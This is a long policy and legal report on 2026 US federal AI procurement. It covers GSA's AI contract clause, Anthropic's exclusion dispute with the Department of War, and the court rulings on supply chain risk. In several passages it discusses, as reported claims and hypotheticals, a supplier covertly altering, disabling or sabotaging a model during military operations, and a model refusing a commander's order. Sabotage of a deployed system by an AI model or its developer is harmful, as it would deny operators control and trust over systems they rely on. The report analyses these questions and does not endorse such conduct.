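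Hegseth applied the same idea to the military in his January memorandum. He barred models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers and gave his AI office 90 days to create benchmarks for objectivity. Those benchmarks were to be a primary criterion for choosing models.

For purchases through GSA, these conditions became part of a contract clause that went through two drafts in 2026. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), also gave agencies a license for "any lawful Government purpose" and said that a model must not refuse a request because of its supplier's "discretionary policies". This would have overridden a supplier's usage policy, but GSA added that suppliers would not have to retrain their models, which left it unclear what should happen when a refusal came from training. If a supplier had trained a model to follow one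 of its policies, the refusal would apparently have broken the rule, yet GSA couldn't have used the rule to require retraining, the one reliable fix.

GSA (2026) published a much revised draft of its AI clause on June 17. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, noted that this version limited the license to the purposes and scope of each contract or order. The draft also dropped diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of "ideological dogmas" but kept the "unbiased AI principles", which required models to be truthful and nonpartisan. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that raised objections to the draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

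The final clause took effect on October 19. It drops most of the language about unbiased principles, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations, so it applies now, before any formal rulemaking.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | No "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | No "ideological dogmas" | "Reasonable efforts" to make answers accurate and objective |
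| Suspending a model | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Supplier's share of removal costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, without a cap | Reasonable costs, with a cap | At most 25% of the affected order |

The final wording is milder, but suppliers still have reason to worry about how the government will judge their models. Officials may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and may add other factors they choose. An agency can reasonably ask for accurate answers, since a slanted model could affect the work of thousands of staff. But people disagree about which answers are slanted, and a lab that trains its model to pass the current administration's tests may introduce a new bias.

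The clause requires suppliers to tell the government within seven days about any material change that makes a model more biased, less truthful or less safe. This would be useful whatever one thinks about bias, because it partly addresses the fear that a lab could quietly change its model's behavior through retraining, although it depends on the lab being honest.

The clause also overrides anything in a GSA supplier's standard commercial terms of service that conflicts with it, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley.

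### A test case: purchased location data

Suppose an agency lawfully buys a year of location records for 50 million American phones from a data broker. It wants a model to work out where each owner lives, works and worships, and whom they meet. If a human analyst needed an hour per person, the job would take 25,000 analysts working full-time for a year, and no agency would have tried it. A model could make it affordable without any change in the law, which is what worried Anthropic. Tech Policy Press argues that the treatment of such purchased data appears to be central to the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

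Assume that the analysis is as lawful as the purchase. The terms then lead to different results:

| Terms | May the agency do it? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Any-lawful-use clause, with no exceptions | Yes | Only whether the analysis is lawful |
| Anthropic's two limits | No | It is mass surveillance of Americans |
| OpenAI, February text | Unclear | Whether purchased records count as "private information" |
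| OpenAI, March amendment | No, if the tracking is deliberate | The purpose of the analysis |
| Google, as reported | Probably, with human oversight | What counts as "appropriate" oversight |
| xAI, as far as is known | Yes | Whether its contract has unpublished exceptions |
| "Lawful operational use" | Yes, on the phrase alone | Whether a company's own contract adds limits |
| GSA's March draft | Yes | The supplier's policy would not justify a refusal |
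| GSA's June draft | Only if the order covers it | The scope of work the agency wrote |

The first version of OpenAI's agreement prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), which drew on reporting by Axios, it did not prevent the use of personal data bought from brokers. But Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, had said that the agreement did not permit analysis of bulk geolocation data from brokers. Katrina Mulligan, the company's head of national security partnerships, had said that the Pentagon had no legal authority for such work.

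Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* disputes these assurances and argues that the government has long stretched what counts as technically legal. If Mulligan was right, even a clause that allowed any lawful use without further restrictions would forbid the analysis. OpenAI later added explicit wording on purchased data, which suggests that the original text was weaker than its staff had claimed.

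The March amendment rules out the analysis as described, because the agency sets out to track Americans. But the agency could instead say that it's looking for 200 foreign spies whose phones are among the 50 million. The model would still have to process everyone's movements to find them. Tech Policy Press asks how a ban on "deliberate" and "intentional" surveillance applies to information about Americans that an agency collects incidentally in a large dataset. The agency could argue that it was deliberately tracking only the spies. OpenAI's classifiers might detect the bulk analysis, but couldn't easily establish why the agency wanted it.

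Anthropic's limit is simpler because it applies whether or not the surveillance is lawful. It would have borderline cases too, such as counting the phones near a military base without identifying their owners, and Anthropic would probably never learn that the government had done such an analysis. Trump's June memorandum wouldn't settle the matter either, because it bans only "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance. Congress could settle it for every supplier by restricting which records agencies may buy from data brokers or how they may use them.

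## How the Anthropic dispute became a government-wide ban

Anthropic and the Department of War argued about these terms in private emails for months. Then, on February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and within days agencies that had no part in the dispute were switching Claude off. The fullest account is in the August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for Anthropic and drew conclusions that the government rejects, but the two sides agreed on most of the facts.

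### From the first talks to an ultimatum

Amodei's illness in December contributed to weeks of delay in the negotiations over GenAI.mil. Michael wrote to him on January 14 to restart the conversation, according to *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026). Lin described the emails between Michael and Amodei as consistently respectful.

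Michael said Anthropic had proposed on December 4 that exceptions be handled by phone call. In a later memorandum, he expanded this into a charge that the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found nothing to support that charge beyond the two limits.

The next quarrel was over the operation in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Metz's *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*, The Wall Street Journal reported on February 15 that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the operation. Pentagon officials took this as more evidence that the company was resisting military use of its models. In a court declaration, Michael described what seems to be the same episode, in which an unnamed Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, questioned a use of Claude.

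The court record doesn't show what the executive asked. A supplier might reasonably ask whether its product had worked well enough, but a commander would be more worried by a supplier that asked whether the operation was right. Michael didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use of its product. Neither side disputes that Amodei told the Department, before it took any action against the company, that Anthropic had no objection.

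By then both sides were also arguing in public. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI by democracies, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on February 12. Hegseth said the Department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei and Michael wrote to each other about the "noise" in the press.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. The only detailed account in the record comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He said nothing about Claude being unsafe or open to tampering.

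Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the military, the military's partners or any other agency. Hegseth said the Department might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private companies to meet defense needs, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

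A designation implies that Claude is too dangerous for military systems, while an order under the Defense Production Act would have implied that it was too important to lose. The two threats make sense together as bargaining moves, since either would have ended Anthropic's say over how the military used Claude, but they are harder to reconcile as judgments about risk. If Hegseth feared that Anthropic might sabotage Claude, forcing the company to supply it would have given Anthropic a stronger motive to do so.

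Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, began his own talks with the Department the next day. Metz reported that he urged officials not to designate Anthropic, because doing so would strain the Department's relations with the tech industry. He was also negotiating for the work that Anthropic stood to lose.

Anthropic publicly refused the terms on February 26. Amodei wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds" of what current technology could do safely and reliably, and that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Department the access it wanted.

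### The posts of February 27

Trump posted his order on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. Anthropic had already refused, so waiting would probably have changed little. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that was trying to "STRONG-ARM" the Department. He told every agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave agencies "like the Department of War" six months to phase it out. He warned that the company would face "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during that time.

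A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also gave an order that Trump had not, immediately barring any company that did business with the US military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Google and Amazon Web Services are Pentagon contractors, and each owns at least 10% of Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). Taken literally, the order would have made them choose between their investment and their largest government customer. Smaller contractors had a similar problem. In *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, her first decision in the case, Lin pointed out that under the order, a company could not be a defense contractor if it used Claude for its customer service chatbot. Several law firms sent clients alerts suggesting that contractors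 might do best to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic.

Hegseth also required Anthropic to keep serving the Department for up to six months. This was hard to reconcile with calling the company a danger, but the Department had no replacement ready. Two people familiar with the technology told Metz in early March that US forces were using Claude in the war against Iran.

### How fast the civilian agencies followed

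GSA announced that it was removing Anthropic from USAi and from the Multiple Award Schedule. Its administrator, Edward Forst, said building secure AI "demands alignment, trust, and a willingness to make hard calls". Removal from the schedule went further than Trump's order required, because state and local governments can also buy from the schedule and Trump had addressed only federal agencies.

Other agencies moved almost as quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude "effective immediately". State Department staff received internal messages instructing them to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor, "per POTUS". On Saturday, February 28, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to authorize a Claude model. On Monday, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and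 it had removed Claude from its systems by the end of the week.

The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on March 3 until it received further guidance. Leaders at Homeland Security ordered firewalls to block Anthropic's tools. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Claude and sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

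Agencies could have read Trump's six-month phase-out as applying to them, but few seem to have tried. The ban took effect fastest where Claude was easiest to give up, while the Department that called it a security risk kept using it. For many agencies, Claude was one chatbot among several, and the government later told a court that dropping it was "internal IT housekeeping". That may be fair for an office that used Claude to draft letters, but the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was disabling Claude and also told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that it didn't know what would stop working.

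Lin found that eight civilian agencies had issued orders to end their use of Claude and that five others had taken only interim steps. Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence that four more, including the Social Security Administration and the National Endowment for the Arts, had taken any action. In March, Lin had illustrated the reach of Trump's order by saying that it would bar the arts endowment from using Claude to design its website.

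### Michael's memorandum

The Department wrote down its reasons after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael's four-page memorandum, the only analysis of the risk in the court record, is dated Monday, March 2, one business day after the posts. An outside vendor produced a "due diligence" report on Anthropic on February 26, after Hegseth's ultimatum, but Lin found no evidence in it of the risks Michael described.

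Michael wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that their behavior could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. He argued that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation if it thought the military had crossed one of Anthropic's limits. The Department would then be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

He then argued that a series of steps by Anthropic had turned a manageable business negotiation into "an unacceptable national security threat". In his account, the risk grew when the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, again when it asked for an approval role, and further when it used the negotiations for "public relations" and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Finally, he said, its leaders had questioned a use of Claude that their own terms allowed.

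The best case for the memorandum is that trust matters more when a buyer can't inspect what it's buying. Nobody can yet read a model's internal numbers and be sure how it will behave in a war, whereas an engineer can check a bridge whatever the builder's politics. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) makes the related argument that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses".

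During the lawsuit, the government dropped the memorandum's most alarming claim, that Anthropic might well shut off or alter Claude before or during an operation. Michael repeated the claim in a March 17 declaration. After Anthropic explained that it had no access to models it had delivered, he discussed only the risk from new versions in his next declaration, a week later. The government eventually told Lin that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern". It also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in itself than any other company's model.

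The only remaining evidence was Anthropic's conduct, which is weak evidence that it intended sabotage. The company had stated its objections openly and offered to help the Department change suppliers, whereas a saboteur would have had more reason to accept the terms and keep quiet.

### What the designation covered

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received his letter the next day. The letter was much narrower than his post. It cited Section 3252 and, as the government described it in court, excluded Anthropic only from contracts and subcontracts for national security systems. A second notice with the same date relied on the 2018 supply chain law. Anthropic said it did not receive the determination behind that notice until March 19, ten days after it sued.

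A defense contractor that used Claude for its own customer service would have had to read the orders closely:

| Order | What it prohibited | Could the contractor keep its chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, February 27 | Use of Anthropic's technology by any federal agency | Yes |
| Hegseth's post, February 27 | Any commercial activity between military contractors and Anthropic | No |
| Section 3252 letter, March 3 | Anthropic's products in national security systems | Yes |
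| Notice under the 2018 law, March 3 | Claude in contractors' work on defense contracts | Yes |
| Memorandum from the Department's chief information officer, March 5 | Anthropic's products on all Department systems after 180 days, and in defense contracts | Probably, if it was separate from defense work |

Only Hegseth's post would have required the contractor to give up its chatbot. The government later admitted that no statute supported that part of the post, but Hegseth had not withdrawn it when Lin ruled in August. A cautious contractor therefore had to decide whether Hegseth meant what he had written, and the Department of War could punish a wrong guess by not renewing a contract.

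### Talks continue, and Mythos arrives

On the morning of March 4, Michael sent Amodei the email saying "we are very close here". He had discussed Anthropic's latest draft with the Department's lawyers and appears to have attached new wording. He wrote that he hoped it would work because he was "running out of time". Two days earlier, he had described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat. When Amodei said publicly that talks were continuing, Michael replied that there were "no active" negotiations, according to Metz.

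The government argued that the email helped its case, because the Department would not have kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements if it had wanted to punish the company for them. Lin disagreed, and thought officials were prepared to make a deal quietly once they had made a public example of Anthropic.

The email is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, because signing new terms would not have stopped Anthropic from tampering with its next model. The government told the court that it had this concern regardless of the Department's contractual rights. Michael could perhaps have argued that Anthropic's willingness to drop its limits would have shown it could be trusted, but his memorandum doesn't.

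On March 26, Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation, but left the Department free to choose other suppliers. Her case did not cover the designation under the 2018 law. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that designation on April 8, so contractors still could not use Claude on defense contracts, as MeriTalk reported. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

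Between these decisions, Anthropic gave the government a new reason to want its products. On April 7 it announced Project Glasswing, a program to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It briefed senior officials at several agencies before releasing the model outside the company, and later gave government partners access. On April 17, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos.

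Lin cited news reports from around this time that the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules for agencies to use the model. NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had already begun deploying it. NASA had cut off at least some of its access to Anthropic's services only weeks before. The NSA's interest is more surprising, because the agency is part of the Department of War, which was still defending its designation of the company.

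The government did not explain this to Lin. It might have said that using a model to look for software flaws, with experts checking its findings, is much less risky than relying on it in a command system. That distinction would be reasonable, but it also suggests that officials could have limited where they used Claude instead of banning it everywhere.

### Relations from June to December

The relationship got worse again in June, when the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, but it recovered within weeks. In an interview published on June 19, Trump said he might have seen the company as a national security threat the week before but no longer did (Reuters, *Trump tells Axios he no longer views Anthropic as national security threat*, 2026). He had just met Anthropic's chief executive at the G7 summit and said the company had "behaved very responsibly" (Constantin,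 *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat*, 2026). A week later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Mythos for release to companies and agencies after deciding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*, 2026).

Anthropic had also changed who spoke for it. Tom Brown, a co-founder, spoke several times with Lutnick and took a more prominent role in dealing with the White House, according to *Lutnick* (Curi, 2026). In early September, Lutnick introduced Brown to a room of G20 ministers, and Brown praised a Trump post supporting data centers. Asked whether he trusted Amodei, Lutnick said, "We trust Anthropic," and added that the company had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side".

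On September 3, Michael publicly disagreed with Lutnick, writing on X that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" at the Department and for the defense industry (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). He was right about the formal position. Lin had struck down the Section 3252 designation a week earlier, but the designation under the 2018 law remained in place. Lutnick's department had settled its own dispute with Anthropic, but he had no authority over the Pentagon's.

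The D.C. Circuit upheld the remaining designation on September 25. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. In early December 2026, civilian agencies could again order Claude through GSA at a discount, but contractors still couldn't use it on Pentagon contracts.

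## The legal powers to exclude a supplier, and how courts have read them

Hegseth excluded Anthropic under two laws on the same day, and the courts that reviewed his decisions reached opposite results. He also had milder ways to drop a supplier.

### From not renewing to a national security exclusion

The mildest option is to stop buying from the supplier. An agency can let a contract expire without finding the supplier at fault, and the supplier has no right to a renewal. But the agency may not withhold work to punish the supplier for its opinions, because the Supreme Court extended First Amendment protection against such retaliation to government contractors in 1996.

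Officials can also end a contract early. If they terminate it for the government's convenience, they do not have to show that the supplier did anything wrong, but the government must pay for the work already done. They can terminate it for cause only if the supplier failed to perform, and the supplier may then have to pay some of the government's extra costs.

Officials can suspend or debar contractors they consider dishonest or unreliable. A suspension is a temporary bar, usually during an investigation or a court case. Debarment usually lasts no more than three years. Both apply across the executive branch, so a company barred by the Navy generally can't sell to the Treasury either.

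Section 3252 and the 2018 law let officials exclude a supplier because of what might happen. Congress wrote Section 3252 in 2010 because it feared that the globalization of the technology industry had left military networks open to attack, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Section 3252 covers national security systems, such as those for intelligence, weapons or command of forces. The 2018 law lets the head of an agency keep a supplier's information technology out of that agency's contracts and subcontracts.

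| Power | Who decides | What they must find | Notice to the supplier | Reach | Where to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not renewing | Contracting officer | Nothing | None beyond the contract's own terms | One contract | Few options, apart from a constitutional claim or a protest over the next contract |
| Termination | Contracting officer | The government's convenience, or a failure to perform | Written notice, often with time to fix a failure | One contract | Board of contract appeals or Court of Federal Claims |
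| Suspension or debarment | An agency's debarring official | Evidence of misconduct or serious failure | Before a debarment, or at the start of a suspension | New contracts across the executive branch | District court |
| Section 3252 | Secretary of War | Exclusion is necessary to reduce supply chain risk, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | None required in advance | National security systems | District court |
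| The 2018 law | Head of the agency | The same two findings | Before the decision, unless the matter is urgent | The agency's information technology, including contractors' work for it | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Debarment reaches more agencies than either supply chain law, but the supply chain laws are harsher in most respects, because an exclusion under them can be permanent and marks the supplier as a danger to national security. Trump's order of February 27 went beyond all five powers, because it applied to every agency permanently, without any finding or hearing.

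Under Section 3252, the Secretary must consult procurement officials, put his findings in writing and tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered. Congress required these checks instead of a hearing. The Department's regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.

Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explained that Anthropic had to sue in two courts because only the D.C. Circuit can review a designation under the 2018 law, and that court generally can't be the first to hear the company's other claims. The Department could have avoided much of this litigation by winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement. Instead it relied on a law that the government has rarely used, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation, so the judges had few precedents.

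### Two definitions of supply chain risk

Officials can use either law only against a "supply chain risk", but Congress defined the phrase differently each time.

| Part of the definition | Section 3252 | The 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who might act | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
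| What they might do it to | A national security system | Information technology, or the data on it |
| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |

The laws differ most clearly in whose actions they cover. "Adversary" suggests a hostile power or someone working for one. In 2012, the Department's own instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The 2018 law's "any person" plainly includes an American company with a security clearance, so Anthropic couldn't escape that law just by showing it was loyal.

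The important change for deciding which acts count is from "subvert" to "manipulate". To subvert a system is to act deliberately and without its owner's approval, but a person can manipulate a lever or a spreadsheet innocently. Most of the disagreement in the D.C. Circuit was about whether Congress meant "manipulate" in that innocent sense or in a sinister one.

### Judge Lin's ruling of August 27

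Lin decided the California case on the written record. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same thing even without the speech.

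The government argued that the case involved a contract and no speech. Lin replied that contract talks can raise questions of great public concern, as the Supreme Court had held about bargaining between governments and public employees' unions. She relied on the officials' own words as evidence of motive. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had cited its statements to the press in his memorandum as a reason to distrust it.

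The other side has a reasonable argument. Anthropic had talked about AI safety for years without penalty, and the Department acted only after the company refused the contract terms. When Hegseth threatened a designation on February 24, he made it conditional on that refusal and didn't tell the company to stop speaking.

Lin answered that officials had accepted the same limits for two years, and that no one had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. She also thought the refusal couldn't fully explain the designation, since the government said it would have feared tampering whatever its contract allowed. The February 24 ultimatum is awkward for both sides because it suggests that Hegseth cared more about the terms than about the speech, but also that he didn't really expect sabotage.

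Courts usually give the government more room when it acts as an employer or a buyer than when it regulates the public. Lin found that officials had gone beyond a buyer's role by barring Anthropic from all federal work and telling private companies to avoid it. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the looser test for buyers. At the hearing, she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, and its lawyer would not say yes or no. Thayer thinks Lin should have upheld the designation, but he agrees with her that officials can't end judicial review by invoking national security, and he accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.

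Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair hearing. Reputational damage alone doesn't normally create a right to one, but Anthropic had also lost its right to compete for government work. Lin drew on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Officials must warn the company, disclose the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing before acting, unless they can show a specific need for haste. They may act first if, for example, a suspected terrorist group could move its money after a warning.

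If Anthropic had been able to reply earlier, it could have corrected Michael's belief that the company could disable Claude during an operation, and that might have changed the decision. Fears about future models weren't urgent, since the Department controlled when to install them.

Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in Section 3252. She read the definition as covering hacks and other covert acts, and noted that Congress had been concerned about "counterfeit or malicious code". A supplier that argues openly about its contract is not acting covertly. The Department can reply that it has the expertise to predict threats, but Lin thought that even with the greatest deference, it needed some specific reason to suspect sabotage.

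The Department had also broken its own procedures. Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. His six letters to congressional committees were identical. The risk assessment came from Michael, who had been negotiating with the company, although the regulations required one from the under secretary for intelligence. The Department conceded the procedural errors but called them harmless. Lin disagreed, reasoning that Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information.

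Hegseth's ban on contractors doing other business with Anthropic was the easiest part of the case to decide. The government had no statute authorizing the ban, so it argued only that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote.

Anthropic entirely lost one claim, that Trump exceeded his constitutional powers when he told every agency to stop using its technology. Lin found that the company had mentioned several procurement laws in passing without bringing a claim under any of them. Under Supreme Court precedent, a president does not violate the Constitution merely by exceeding his statutory authority.

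This loss could matter in a later case. Lin stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's order because it was retaliatory and came without a hearing. She didn't hold that a president lacks the power to tell all agencies to drop a product. If a president gave a similar order in neutral language, after warning the company and hearing its reply, the company would have a much weaker case.

### The D.C. Circuit's 2-1 ruling of September 25

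In its first ruling on the other designation, on April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it during the lawsuit. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI in wartime. They were deciding which side would suffer more from waiting, and they scheduled arguments quickly so that Anthropic wouldn't have to wait long.

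The same three judges heard those arguments on May 19. Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Whitford (2026) reported that Karen Henderson called the Department's actions "spectacular overreach".

The Department reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it on June 3. Anthropic then filed a second petition to protect its position, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026). The court combined the two petitions and asked for more briefs. In September, it rejected both in an opinion Katsas wrote for himself and Rao.

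#### Motive and control

Anthropic argued that Congress had aimed the 2018 law at hostile states and "other bad actors", so an exclusion required some sign of ill intent. The majority found no such requirement in the definition and focused on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court, but it quotes the opinion fairly closely.

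On this reading, a supplier could be a risk even if it had excellent reasons for the limits it set. If a model refuses a commander's order during a battle, the commander has the same problem whether the developer acted from malice or conscience. The majority's approach also means officials do not have to prove what a company's leaders secretly intend, which they can rarely do.

Training matters because the definition covers manipulation of a product's "design" and "production" as well as its operation. Anthropic has no access to a delivered copy of Claude, but it decides how to train the next one. The D.C. Circuit relied on earlier refusals that government users had encountered, and on the recent disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation. The majority concluded that the Department couldn't be sure Claude would perform as needed.

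The Department's own testing and its freedom to keep the old version weaken this argument. The majority could fairly reply that no set of tests covers every situation in a war and that keeping an outdated model has its own drawbacks, but both points apply to any model the Department doesn't build itself.

#### Notice

Under the 2018 law, an agency must warn a supplier and let it respond before excluding it, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. Hegseth claimed urgency, but Anthropic says he did so in "a single conclusory sentence", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The majority treated any mistake here as harmless.

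The majority's reasoning probably rests on its finding that the Department promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then gave the company a fair chance to contest it. The majority rejected Anthropic's constitutional claim to a hearing for the same reason. The Department's decision in June gives this view some support, because officials had heard Anthropic's objections by then and still reached the same conclusion.

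But the June decision is weak evidence of what officials would have done in February. By June, the Department was defending the designation in two courts, and a reversal would have been embarrassing. The ruling is also hard to reconcile with the Hesai decision, in which the same appeals court said it "cannot presume" that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic complains that it has received "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations".

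#### Retaliation

The majority held that the Department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. If this is right, the First Amendment claim fails, because a buyer may turn down a seller who won't accept the terms the buyer needs.

The ruling conflicts with Lin's partly because the courts reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed a set that included Trump's angry post and a ban on contractors' private business, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed a single exclusion, which looks more like an ordinary purchasing decision. But this doesn't fully reconcile the rulings. Lin also found that the Section 3252 designation was retaliation. Hegseth signed that designation and the exclusion before the D.C. Circuit on the same day, after the same quarrel, so at least one court must be wrong about why he acted.

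Lin's view of the motive seems more persuasive, because officials cited Anthropic's public statements when they explained the risk, and a buyer that only wanted better terms could have gone to another seller. The evidence isn't one-sided, though, since the Department did want the contract term and had threatened an exclusion before Amodei's public refusal.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson dissented on the meaning of the 2018 law. She thought Congress had written it to stop "nefarious actors" from committing "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had stated its limits openly and put them in a contract, so she would have held that the law didn't apply.

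The two sides used similar rules of interpretation. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the words before it, and "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage and malicious code, which favors Henderson. But Congress attached "maliciously" only to introducing an unwanted function, and it might have left the word out if every act on the list already required malice. "Extract data" can also describe routine activity.

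The law's history may help decide between them. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to other threats. Henderson used the legislative history as well as the text. A judge who thinks only the enacted words count as law would give that history less weight.

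She objected mainly to the consequences of the majority's reading. Under that reading, she wrote, a contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Department finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty". The word "risk" would then cover something suppliers do openly every day.

### Both readings applied to a software license

Suppose a company sells the Army a mapping program under a contract that licenses only 500 people to use it. The company might enforce that limit in the program or trust the Army to follow it. It releases a new version every year.

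| What the company does | Supply chain risk on the majority's reading? | On Henderson's reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits users only in the contract | Perhaps, because it could add a lock in the next version | No |
| Makes the program refuse the 501st user | Yes, because it controls the program and denies a use | No |
| Announces that the next version will drop a feature the Army uses | Probably | No |
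| Hides code that shuts the program down during a war | Yes | Yes |

Every large software company does something like the second row. The majority's dictionary meanings fit it closely, because the company has set up its product to block a use. Nobody would normally call this a threat to national security, and the Army could solve the problem by buying another license.

The government might answer that meeting the definition isn't enough for an exclusion, since the Secretary must also find that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. A dispute over the 501st user should fail both tests. But these requirements protect suppliers only if judges examine the Secretary's findings closely. The majority said national security judgments deserve "more deference", and when Lin reviewed the Section 3252 designation, she saw only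 standard wording on less intrusive measures.

The first row is closest to Anthropic's two limits, which were only contractual. The majority needed more than the contract to find a risk, so it also relied on Anthropic's habit of training limits into Claude and the possibility that the company would do the same with these two. Any company that updates its software could also add a restriction, though a changed line of code is usually easier to find than a changed tendency in a model.

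Henderson's reading handles the ordinary license better, but her phrase "deceptive means" might not cover an open threat. The mapping company could announce, for example, that it will disable the program if the Army enters a particular war. That would deceive no one, yet most people would call it sabotage, and the Army would have good reason to remove the program at once. A better test might be whether a supplier intends to interfere with a system against the customer's rights, with or without warning.

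The Department also argued to Lin that ordinary purchasing powers don't deal well with subcontractors. If Palantir sells a product that includes Claude, declining to renew a contract with Anthropic wouldn't remove Claude from that product. Lin pointed to the debarment rules, which bar most subcontracts above $45,000 with a debarred company. But those rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include Claude, and the Department would first need grounds to debar Anthropic.

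The Department already had a simpler solution, because the any-lawful-use clause that Hegseth had ordered in January was meant for prime contractors' contracts too. A prime contractor that couldn't get Anthropic to allow any lawful use would have to use another model. Changing many contracts would take too long in a real emergency. But Hegseth allowed the Department up to six months to move away from Claude, which suggests that it could have waited for at least some of the contract changes.

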